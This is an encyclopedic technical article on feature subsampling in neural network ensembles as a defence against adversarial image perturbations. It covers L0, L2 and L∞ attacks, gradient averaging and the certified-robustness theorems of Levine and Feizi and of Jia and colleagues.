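# Feature subsampling in neural network ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples

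## Adversarial perturbations, ensembles and random feature subsets

Feature subsampling builds a classifier out of many predictors, each of which receives only part of the input. In image recognition, each predictor might receive a different random tenth of the pixels, and the classifier returns the answer that most of them give. Researchers have used the idea since the 1990s to improve accuracy, and since the late 2010s to defend neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. The defence relies on the fact that an alteration cannot mislead a predictor that never receives the altered part. How well this reasoning holds depends mostly on whether the attacker changes a few pixels a lot or all of them a little.

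### Images, perturbations and their size

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". A neural network computes a score for every label through layers of weighted sums and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. A feature is one coordinate of the input. In most image studies that means one pixel with all its colour values, but *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) uses a random mask that can hide a pixel's red value and keep its green value.

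An adversarial perturbation is the difference between the original image and the altered one. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, put the attacker's task as a minimisation: find the image closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. "Closest" needs a measure, and three are in common use. L0 is the number of features that changed. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Take a greyscale image of only four pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two ways of altering it:

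| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A limit of one changed pixel permits the upper row but not the lower one, while a limit of 0.1 per pixel permits only the lower row. A perturbation under an L0 limit is sparse. It may change a few features by any amount, as a sticker on a traffic sign does. A perturbation under an L2 or L∞ limit is dense, since it may change every feature, but only slightly. For colour images, Levine and Feizi count a pixel once under L0, however many of its colour values change.

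Four labelled image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 784 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images, each with 1,024 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of road signs in 43 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which are commonly input to networks at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels per image.

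*VanillaBench* (2026) lists the usual limits for dense perturbations as 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Limits in different measures are not interchangeable. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, moves the image by roughly 1.7 in L2, more than three times the L2 limit.

### How attackers find perturbations

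Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence except the random draws the system will make at test time. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on one model and applies it to another, hoping that both err in the same way. The official US taxonomy, NIST (2025), treats these three under separate headings. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested and may use any of these kinds of access.

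The workhorse of white-box testing is projected gradient descent. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the true label, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way (despite the name, the attacker climbs), pulls the image back inside the permitted limit if the step has left it, and repeats:

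$$x^{j+1} = \Pi\left(x^j + v^j\right)$$

Here $v^j$ is the step and $\Pi$ the pull back to the nearest permitted image.

Random masks disrupt this procedure because the gradient under one mask gives no information about the pixels that mask hides, and the next mask will hide others. Attackers respond with gradient averaging, also called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker draws several masks, computes the gradient under each and follows the average, which produces a perturbation that works on average over masks. Hosseini and colleagues used ten masks per step in their tests.

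Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. During training, the developer attacks the training images with projected gradient descent and teaches the network to label the results correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits the standard formulation to Madry and colleagues, who posed it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

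The inner maximum is the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer minimum runs over the network's weights $\theta$. The method works, but it lengthens training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. For instance, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an ImageNet network with 75.0% clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and 53.6% robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The attack was AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four methods, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two variants of projected gradient descent, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

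### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs are combined into one answer. The ensemble can average its members' probabilities or let each member vote for one label, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose three members must choose between "stop" and "yield", and they assign "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaging gives about 0.57 and returns "stop", while voting returns "yield" by two to one. Voting discards the members' confidence, but it makes it easy to count how many votes an attacker must change.

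Ensembles offer some resistance even when every member receives the whole image. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged their output probabilities. A one-step gradient attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03 cut a single network's accuracy from 79.8% to 17.8%. The same perturbations, computed on one member, left the ensemble at 45.4%. An attack that followed the average gradient of all ten members reduced the ensemble to 33.0%, so a good part of its apparent protection came from the first attack targeting only one member.

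In the same experiments, an eight-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02 reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 52.3% when it followed one member's gradient. Following the average gradient of all ten members reduced accuracy only to 68.3%, even though the average describes the ensemble better. Strauss and colleagues suspect that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and interfered with one another. A defender who tested only the averaged attack would have overestimated the ensemble's accuracy under attack by at least 16 points.

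### Ho's random subspace method, and how it differs from bagging

Giving each ensemble member its own features comes from work on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of threshold tests. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) picked a random subset of the features, set the others to a constant such as zero, grew a full tree on all the training examples, and repeated this with new subsets. To classify a new input, the method reduces it to each tree's subset in the same way and averages the trees' probabilities. An earlier conference version, *Random Decision Forests*, used random sets of 100 or 200 features from handwritten digits of 20 by 20 pixels, and accuracy rose almost steadily as the number of trees grew.

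Ho was concerned with overfitting, and neither paper involves an attacker. But Ho pointed out that a tree's output is the same for any two inputs that differ only in features the tree does not use, and the later defence relies on this property.

Bagging sounds similar but lacks this property. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, mentions both as ways of growing varied trees. In bagging, each member trains on examples drawn at random with replacement from the training set, so it gets on average 63.2% of the distinct examples, with all their features. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, explain that a bagged member receives the full test input at prediction time, while a member with subsampled features receives only its own coordinates. A single altered pixel therefore reaches every member of a bagged ensemble.

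Random feature subsets can also make the ensemble members differ more. On a DNA dataset with 180 features, Ho found that two trees built on random feature subsets gave the same answer on about 75% of test cases, compared with 91% for two bagged trees. The forest built on feature subsets was more accurate than the bagged forest, even though the individual bagged trees were sometimes better.

Random forests combine bagging with a new random subset of features at every split of every tree. This is fine for accuracy but poor for defence, because a tree with many splits can end up using almost any feature. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) observes that a few features appear in most of the trees of a random forest, which makes those features easy targets.

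### Three designs for neural networks

An ensemble of separately trained networks, each with its own fixed random subset of pixels, is closest to Ho's method. The defender draws the subsets, which may overlap, once before training, and nothing is random after that. An attacker with a copy of the system knows which pixels each member uses and can compute the gradient of the whole ensemble without guessing. Keeping the subsets secret helps only against an attacker without a copy. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness after training by picking a few members at random to answer each query. It also chooses the subsets by a score that favours important and noise-resistant features, whereas Ho drew them at random. Its tests used synthetic data and assumed a black-box attacker, so they provide little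 evidence about images under white-box attack.

A single network can also serve as every member of the ensemble. The developer trains it on images with random pixels hidden, then at test time runs it many times on the same image, each time with a fresh mask. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) describes this as the form of Ho's method that has spread through security work: one base model, uniformly random subsets of k out of d features, and a majority vote. In defences of language models, the features are words instead of pixels. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation follows the same pattern, as does the pixel dropping of Hosseini and colleagues. The latter hides each value independently with a set probability, the drop rate, so the number of retained values varies slightly between masks.

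When the system draws fresh masks for each evaluation, an attacker can know the weights, the number of retained pixels and the rule for drawing masks, but cannot know the masks in advance. This hinders the attacker less as the number of masks grows. The outcome of an attack on a single mask depends partly on chance, but with thousands of masks the vote settles close to a fixed value, which the attacker can estimate using other masks drawn by the same rule.

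The network still has to receive some number in place of a hidden pixel. Hosseini and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1 and multiply the hidden ones by zero, which turns them into mid-range values. Levine and Feizi instead double the colour channels by storing each value alongside its inverse, so that a hidden pixel, which is zero in every channel, differs from every real colour, including black.

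The strictest arrangement gives each ensemble member a disjoint subset of the features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a method of this kind called feature partition aggregation, which divides the pixels among separately trained networks so that each pixel goes to exactly one network. The partition can be random, but Hammoudeh and Lowd found that a regular one works better for images, with each of T members getting every T-th pixel. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so an evenly spaced sample covers more of the picture than a random one of equal size. The defender fixes the partition before training. The attacker may know all of it, because the protection comes from the lack of overlap and doesn't depend on secrecy.

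### What the defender hopes for and what it costs

If every member receives a random tenth of the pixels, changing one pixel alters the input of about a tenth of the members, or of only one member under a disjoint partition. The other members return the same answers as before, so the combined answer stays correct if enough of them were right to begin with. This argument does not apply to a dense perturbation, which changes the pixels that every member receives. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that subsampling could still help in that case, because an attacker who cannot foresee the mask must spread a limited budget over all the pixels, including those that the mask will hide.

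Subsampling gives each member less information to classify with. Levine and Feizi's combined classifier for MNIST reached about 32% accuracy when each mask kept 5 of the 784 pixels, and about 97% when each kept 45. Those 45 pixels are under 6% of the image, so much of a digit is redundant. Ho had expected the method to suit image recognition because of this redundancy. Photographs of animals are harder to classify than digits, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that when two pixels go to different members, no member can use the relation between them. Redundancy does not fully make up for this loss. In their CIFAR-10 ensemble of 115 networks, each network receives eight or nine pixels.

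Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the trade is worth making. A proof shows that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the ensemble's combined answer if the vote is lopsided enough. A certified measurement applies such a proof to each image in a test set. It yields the certified accuracy, which is the share of images with a correct and guaranteed label at a given limit. It also yields the median certified robustness, which is the largest number of changed features at which that share is still at least half. If the masks are random, the guarantee holds with a stated high probability. An attack experiment yields robust accuracy. At the same limit, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robustness, and robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. In a re-evaluation, researchers attack a published defence again, usually with methods built for it. *Reducing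 information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes adaptive attacks, attacks of several types, and a check that each attack ran until it stopped improving.

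## How many ensemble members one perturbation can affect

Counting gives the exact share of ensemble members that receive an altered pixel from a sparse perturbation. A dense perturbation reaches every member, so its success depends on how strongly it can affect them all at once.

### Counting the subsets that a sparse perturbation misses

Suppose an image has d pixels, a member receives a random k of them, and the attacker changes ρ pixels. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ equally likely subsets. A subset misses every change if all its k pixels come from the d − ρ unchanged ones, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ subsets meet that condition. The chance that a member is untouched is therefore

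$$\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{\rho-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{d-i}\right) \approx \left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)^{\rho}$$

where the approximation holds if ρ is small compared with d. Levine and Feizi build their voting guarantee on this ratio. In their MNIST setting, with d = 784 and k = 45, a single changed pixel misses about 94% of the subsets, and eight changed pixels miss about 62%. The members with the other 38% receive at least one altered pixel, which may or may not mislead them.

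| Changed pixels (of 784) | Untouched, k = 5 | Untouched, k = 45 | Untouched, k = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 8 | 95% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 45, the share of untouched members drops below half at 12 changed pixels and reaches zero at 740, when fewer than 45 of the 784 pixels remain unchanged. Image size hardly matters at a fixed drop rate. If each member receives a random tenth of the pixels, eight changed pixels leave about 43% of members untouched on both MNIST and ImageNet. Larger images help only to the extent that members can manage with a smaller share of the pixels.

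When one network votes over fresh random masks, the attacker gains nothing by choosing pixels carefully, because any eight pixels miss the same share of all possible subsets. Careful choice does help against a small ensemble with fixed, overlapping subsets. If 20 networks each use 45 random pixels, eight arbitrary pixels leave about 12 of the networks untouched on average. But about 20 of the 784 pixels will belong to four or more subsets, and an attacker with a copy of the system can start with those and usually affect all 20 networks by changing eight pixels. Disjoint subsets prevent this. With 17 networks that each use about 46 pixels, eight changed pixels affect at most eight networks.

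### Dense perturbations: a linear illustration

The count is useless against a perturbation that changes every pixel. A simple linear example shows what disjoint subsets can still do in that case, although real networks are not linear.

Let T members use disjoint sets of pixels, and let member t compute the score $s_t(x) = w_t \cdot x + b_t$, which is positive when the member is right. The weights $w_t$ are zero outside the member's own pixels. The ensemble averages the scores. The gradient of each score is simply $w_t$, and the gradients of two different members are orthogonal, because no pixel has a nonzero weight in both. If all the gradients have the same Euclidean length g, the gradient of the average has length

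$$\left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\right\|_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{T g^2} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, an L2 attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L2 norm of the gradient, while an L∞ attack of size ε raises it by ε times the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For linear scores, this rule is exact. An L2 attack can lower one member's score by εg, but the average by only εg/√T. An L∞ attack can lower the average by the mean of the reductions it could achieve against each member separately, so the ensemble gives no added protection.

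For example, split 784 pixels among 16 members with 49 pixels each, give every weight a size of 1 (so that g = 7), and assume that the image leaves room for the changes:

| Attacker's limit | Largest drop in one member's score | Largest drop in the average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 5 pixels, each by up to 1 | 5 | 0.31 | 16-fold |
| L2: total length 0.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 4-fold |
| L∞: 0.1 per pixel | 4.9 | 4.9 | none |

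The three results differ because each norm combines perturbations of separate pixels differently. Their sizes add under L0, the squares of their sizes add under L2, and only the largest counts under L∞. To perturb all 16 members as strongly as one, the attacker needs 16 times the L0 budget and four times the L2 budget, but the same L∞ budget. If the ensemble votes instead of averaging, the attacker needs a somewhat smaller L2 perturbation, because flipping about half of the T members is enough. This takes about √(T/2) times the length that flips one.

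Hosseini and colleagues suggest that an attacker who cannot foresee the mask must spread a limited perturbation budget over all the pixels. Under an L2 limit, a random tenth of the pixels would receive about a third (√0.1) of the length of an evenly spread perturbation. An L∞ limit restricts each pixel's change separately, so the attacker has no total budget to spread.

Even for L2, the √T gain may overstate the benefit of using an ensemble, because it compares the ensemble with a single member that receives only 49 pixels, which nobody would deploy alone. The average of linear scores is also a linear score, with weights $w_t/T$ on each member's pixels, so one linear classifier on the full image could make the same decisions with the same robustness.

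A smaller gradient also doesn't by itself make a model more robust. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) points out that multiplying a model's output by a constant changes its margin (the lead of the correct label's score) without changing its robustness. The average is harder to attack only if averaging shrinks the margin less than the gradient. If members that receive a few pixels each are unsure or wrong about an image, the margin shrinks too. The fourfold reduction in gradient length also depends on the 16 gradients being equally long. If one is ten times as long as the others, the average gradient is only about 1.5 times shorter than a typical member's.

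### Perturbation directions that members share

Outside the linear case, researchers often measure how far members' weaknesses coincide by comparing the directions of their gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reason that a perturbation fools an ensemble only if it lies in the set of adversarial directions that several members share. They use the cosine similarity of two members' loss gradients as a measure of this overlap:

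$$\cos(\nabla J_a, \nabla J_b) = \frac{\nabla J_a \cdot \nabla J_b}{\|\nabla J_a\|_2 \, \|\nabla J_b\|_2}$$

When the value is near 1, a step that hurts one member also hurts the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five networks with a loss that penalised high similarity. Every network received whole images. On CIFAR-10, with one type of network and an L∞ limit of 0.03, the strongest of their five transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble and 50.0% for one trained with the penalty. Clean accuracy was 88.9% without the penalty and 84.0% with it.

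Members that use disjoint sets of pixels have gradients with a cosine similarity of exactly zero, at every input and with no special training. This gives some protection against L2 attacks, because when T gradients are mutually orthogonal, no L2 perturbation can achieve more than 1/√T of its full first-order effect on all of them at once. But against an L∞ attack on the averaged score, disjoint members offer no more protection than members with identical gradients. An example with two pixels shows why. If two members share both pixels and have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the gradients are orthogonal and their second components cancel. The average gradient is (1, 0), and an L∞ attack on the average has half the effect of an attack on either member alone. If the gradients are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), as with disjoint pixels, they are still orthogonal but nothing cancels. The attacker can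 change each pixel in the direction that harms the one member using it, and gets the full effect on both members.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a measure with the same weakness. The paper rates an ensemble by the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence at once, with zero as the ideal, and hypothesises that this share tracks robustness. For T orthogonal gradients the share is 1 in 2^T, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 members. This good rating applies only to an attacker who picks directions at random. When the members' confidence gradients are orthogonal, the direction opposite to their sum always lowers every member's confidence, and a white-box attacker can compute it in one step.

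Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) consider almost exactly the case of feature subsampling in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, though only as a thought experiment. If two models train on independent subsets of the features, an attack designed for one should not transfer to the other, but an attack on a model that uses all the features should still fool both. In a small demonstration, they also added two specially coded pixels to images of the digits 3 and 7, so that a linear model ignored the code and a quadratic model relied on it. The adversarial perturbation for each model did not fool the other, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations. When models use disjoint pixels, an attacker can always combine perturbations this way, so only a limit on the size of the combined perturbation can prevent the attack.

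Members can also share a vulnerable direction that comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the mean image of the opposite class, by an L2 length of 4, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. These models all received the whole image, but the difference between two class means, restricted to any subset of pixels, is the difference between the class means on that subset. The shift therefore moves every member's input towards the wrong class, whichever pixels the member receives, so I expect members trained on subsets to be vulnerable to it too.

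Apart from the choice of norm, orthogonality at one input can also mislead because gradients change as the input moves. *TRS* (2021) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that an attack transfers between two models. The bounds depend on the similarity of the gradients and on smoothness, meaning how slowly each gradient changes as the input moves. Without smoothness, two models can have orthogonal gradients at an image and still change their answers at almost the same place a short step away. In the experiments, an ensemble trained only for low cosine similarity between gradients had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.01. Under this white-box attack, the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi reached 8.3%, and training for both low similarity and smoothness reached 50.5%. Members with disjoint pixels avoid part of this problem because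 their gradients stay orthogonal wherever the input moves, but they still have the L∞ problem.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) makes a more optimistic argument about majority votes in ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models with nearly equal accuracy. If an attack fools the members independently, or with only weak correlation, the probability that it fools the majority falls exponentially with the number of members. If each member fails independently with probability 0.3, a majority fails with probability 0.16 among five members and 0.05 among 15. Giving the members separate pixels does not make their failures independent, because the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the members and can aim a part of it at each. Under an L∞ limit, changing one member's pixels does not reduce how much the attacker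 can change the others'.

### Random subspaces and the number of input dimensions

Two further results look like support for feature subsampling. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how much longer a perturbation must be if the attacker may move only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation that changes the label and $r^*_S$ the shortest one within the subspace S, then with high probability

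$$\|r^*_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \; \|r^*\|_2$$

The proof requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat, and flatter as m/d shrinks. In experiments on four combinations of network and dataset, from MNIST to ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, the average measured length was within 10% of the formula's prediction for subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions.

The theorem concerns one fixed classifier that uses the whole input, so it does not imply that a member with a tenth of the pixels is √10, or about 3.2, times harder to attack. A random subspace contains only a small part of that classifier's gradient, so an attacker confined to it needs a longer perturbation. A member trained on its own pixel subset has its whole gradient inside that subset, so an attacker who knows the subset does not need a longer perturbation to stay within it. The theorem's subspaces also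 mix all the pixels in random proportions, whereas a pixel subset may happen to contain the few pixels that matter most. Even where the theorem applies, the protection is modest. Fawzi and colleagues note that a subspace with 1% of the dimensions makes the attacker's perturbation only ten times longer, which may still be too faint to see.

The other result, proved by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, is that in many common networks with freshly initialised weights, the entries of the gradient shrink like 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. The gradient's L2 norm therefore stays the same, while its L1 norm, which governs L∞ attacks, grows like √d. To test this after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The L1 norm still grew in proportion to √d, and accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this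 dependence on d and eventually removed it.

Applied to smaller inputs, the result suggests that a member with a tenth of the pixels should be about 3.2 times less sensitive to L∞ attacks. However, the proof relies on random initial weights, and training on a subset changes them. The experiment also added pixels without adding information, whereas subsampling removes information. A member with little information may have to rely more heavily on each pixel it has. In a further experiment, on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution than at reduced resolution. Reduced images are not random pixel subsets, but the comparison shows that having fewer dimensions does not by itself make up for lost detail.

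Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked their first-order approximation with perturbations of at most 0.5% of the brightness range. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about six times larger, and an approximation based on the gradient at the original image is less reliable over that distance.

### Feature instability

Ma and Sun give the most direct theory of what random feature subsets do to a predictor. Their measure, feature instability, asks how much a prediction changes if the developer removes one feature from the data and trains again:

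$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x) - f^{-j}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here f is trained on all d features, $f^{-j}$ is trained without feature j, and the expectation is over the randomness of training. In the basic definition, both training runs use the same random draws.

Their most general result covers any kind of base predictor, neural networks included, as long as its outputs lie between −M and M. If the ensemble averages over infinitely many random subsets, each with a share q of the features, then

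$$\mathrm{FI} \le \frac{M^2}{d-1}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Smaller subsets give a stronger guarantee. Using an ensemble of B members adds an error that shrinks like 1/B, and Ma and Sun estimate that B should be on the order of d(1 − q)/q, where d is the number of features and q is the fraction each member sees. For MNIST, with a tenth of the pixels per member, that is about 7,000 members. This is feasible for one network with many masks, but hardly for separately trained networks.

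For linear regression, they obtain exact limits instead of bounds. They assume independent, normally distributed features, and each member fits a random share p of the n examples using a random share q of the features. The instability has two parts. The first comes from comparing each member with its own refitted version. It makes a single subsampled model erratic, because it does not shrink as the dataset grows and it spikes when the model has about as many features as examples. In an ensemble of B members its weight is only 1/B, so averaging many members makes this part small. The second part comes from comparing different members and shrinks like 1/n.

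Random forests draw new features at every split, so removing one feature early on can alter every later choice. For this recursive subsampling, Ma and Sun bound how far a discrepancy can grow at each step. They first apply the bound to a procedure that builds a linear model one feature at a time, each time taking the best feature from a new random share q. After T steps, the instability of the selection is at most of the order of T²q/((d − 1)(1 − q)), compared with exactly 2T/d without subsampling. The proof therefore shows an advantage for subsampling only in short runs, up to roughly (1 − q)/q steps, or nine at q = 0.1. For a simplified forest whose trees always split at the midpoint, the bound grows even faster. At q = 0.1, it is lower than the figure for a single tree without subsampling only up to a depth of two.

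Ma and Sun suggest that feature stability makes predictors more robust to corrupted or missing features. That is plausible for accidental damage, but feature stability does not imply robustness to an attacker. The measure averages over features, so a predictor that depends entirely on one of 784 pixels can look very stable, while an attacker would change that pixel. The measure also involves retraining after a feature is removed. If two pixels always carry the same value, removing one and retraining may change nothing, yet the deployed model may rely on just one of them, and altering that pixel at test time can change the answer. Finally, the measure removes one feature at a time, while a dense attack alters all of them together.

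The gap is large even for a single pixel. With outputs between −1 and 1, 784 pixels and q = 0.1, the bound limits the root-mean-square change to about 0.012. An attacker who alters one pixel affects a tenth of the members and can move each by at most 2, so the average can shift by up to 0.2, about 17 times as much. An attacker who alters every pixel affects all the members, so the shift is limited only by the full output range of 2.

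## Proofs that a vote over feature subsets cannot be changed

A defender can count the votes on the unaltered image to prove that no change to a few pixels will change the label. One of the two main theorems covers random subsets that may overlap, and the other covers fixed subsets that don't. Both assume the worst case, in which any network that sees an altered pixel may vote for any label.

### Levine and Feizi's theorem for random subsets

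In Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, one network votes on random sets of k pixels out of d. Let $p_i(x)$ be the share of all $\binom{d}{k}$ possible subsets on which the network votes for label i when the image is x. The classifier returns the label with the largest share. The theorem states that if x′ differs from x in at most ρ pixels, then for every label i

$$|p_i(x') - p_i(x)| \le \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

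Here Δ is the share of subsets that contain at least one of ρ given pixels, the complement of the untouched share derived earlier.

To prove it, sort the subsets into those that miss every changed pixel and those that contain at least one. On a subset that misses them all, the network receives exactly the same input from x′ as from x, so it casts the same vote. These votes cancel in the difference:

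$$p_i(x') - p_i(x) = h_i(x') - h_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is the share of all subsets that contain a changed pixel and also produce a vote for i. Neither term can be negative, and neither can exceed Δ, because only a share Δ of the subsets contains a changed pixel at all. The difference therefore lies between −Δ and Δ. If the attacker changes fewer than ρ pixels, fewer subsets contain a change and the bound still holds.

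The guarantee follows at once. If label A has a share above 0.5 + Δ on the original image, it keeps more than half of the votes on the altered one, and no other label can overtake it. For MNIST with k = 45, the condition tightens quickly:

| Changed pixels | Δ | Share A needs on the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | above 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.21 | above 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.38 | above 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.48 | above 0.98 |
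| 12 | 0.51 | above 1.01 (impossible) |

So even a unanimous vote cannot be guaranteed against changes to more than 11 pixels. A better network doesn't raise this limit, because it depends only on d and k. A smaller k raises it, but also gives the network less information and makes unanimous votes rarer.

Levine and Feizi also prove a guarantee based on the gap between A and the runner-up. A's share can fall by at most Δ and any rival's can rise by at most Δ, so A still wins if it leads every rival by more than 2Δ. Suppose A has 80% of the votes and no rival has more than 3%. The majority condition certifies the prediction against changes to six pixels, and the gap condition certifies it against changes to eight. For a unanimous vote, both conditions give the same limit of 11 pixels.

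The proof holds only if the network is deterministic, so that equal inputs produce equal votes, and the values that fill the hidden positions do not depend on the hidden pixels. If a system filled those positions with the average of the whole image, for instance, every changed pixel would slightly alter the input for every subset.

A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaces the dropped pixels with random values, so the input no longer indicates which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi estimate how much information each method keeps for an ImageNet-sized input, treating each colour value as a separate feature. Both methods can certify a prediction against one changed value if 59.6% of the votes are correct and the network receives about a tenth of the original values. Under the simplifying assumption that all images are equally likely, ablation then keeps about 116,000 bits of information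 about the image, compared with about 51,000 for random replacement.

### From a sample of votes to a guarantee

For MNIST with k = 45 there are about 4 × 10⁷³ subsets, too many to compute the true vote shares, so the defender has to estimate them from a sample. Levine and Feizi use the sampling procedure from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). In their experiments, Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 random masks to find the likely winner A, then 10,000 new ones to estimate A's share. The second sample has to be new because A was chosen for doing well in the first, so its share there will tend to be too high.

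If A wins $n_A$ of n votes, the defender replaces the unknown share with a lower confidence bound, the share at which a count of $n_A$ or more would occur with probability exactly α. With α = 0.05 and 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the bound is about 0.895, which is enough for eight pixels (0.878 required) but not for nine (0.914 required). A unanimous sample of 151 masks would support the maximum of 11 pixels, and more masks could not raise this maximum.

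The guarantee now has a failure probability of at most α for any given image, because the sampled masks may overstate A's share and yield a certificate that the true shares don't support. An attacker cannot influence this risk if the system draws new masks each time. The risk can also be reduced with little effect on the certificates. When Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 masks and α = 0.001, the median certificates did not change.

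The certificate applies to the label that would win if all the subsets voted, but the deployed system uses only a sample of them and may pick a different label when the vote is close. It therefore abstains if the lead could be due to chance. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), which reuses the procedure, specifies a two-sided binomial test for this step. If the vote were 5,050 to 4,950, for example, the system would abstain, because 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would produce a lead at least that large about a third of the time. An attacker who stays within a certified limit might still make the vote that close and deny the user an answer, though sampling more subsets makes this less likely.

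### What Jia and colleagues tightened

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the certificate mainly through better use of the sample. In their experiments, Levine and Feizi bounded only the winner's share and assumed that a single rival might hold all the rest. They had proved the gap condition too, but were wary of it, since it requires bounds on every label's share that all hold at once. Jia and colleagues use such bounds, dividing the permitted error equally among the c labels:

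$$\underline{p_A} = B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{c};\, n_A,\, n-n_A+1\right), \qquad \overline{p_j} = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{c};\, n_j+1,\, n-n_j\right)$$

Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the q-th quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Such quantiles are the standard way to compute exact bounds for a binomial proportion. Dividing α by c loosens the bounds only slightly. With 1,000 labels, α = 0.001 and 100,000 masks, the winner's lower bound moves from about 3.1 to 4.8 standard errors below the observed share. If the winner has 90% of the votes, this shift is less than 0.2 percentage points. The change in method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by roughly one to four points, for up to five changed pixels.

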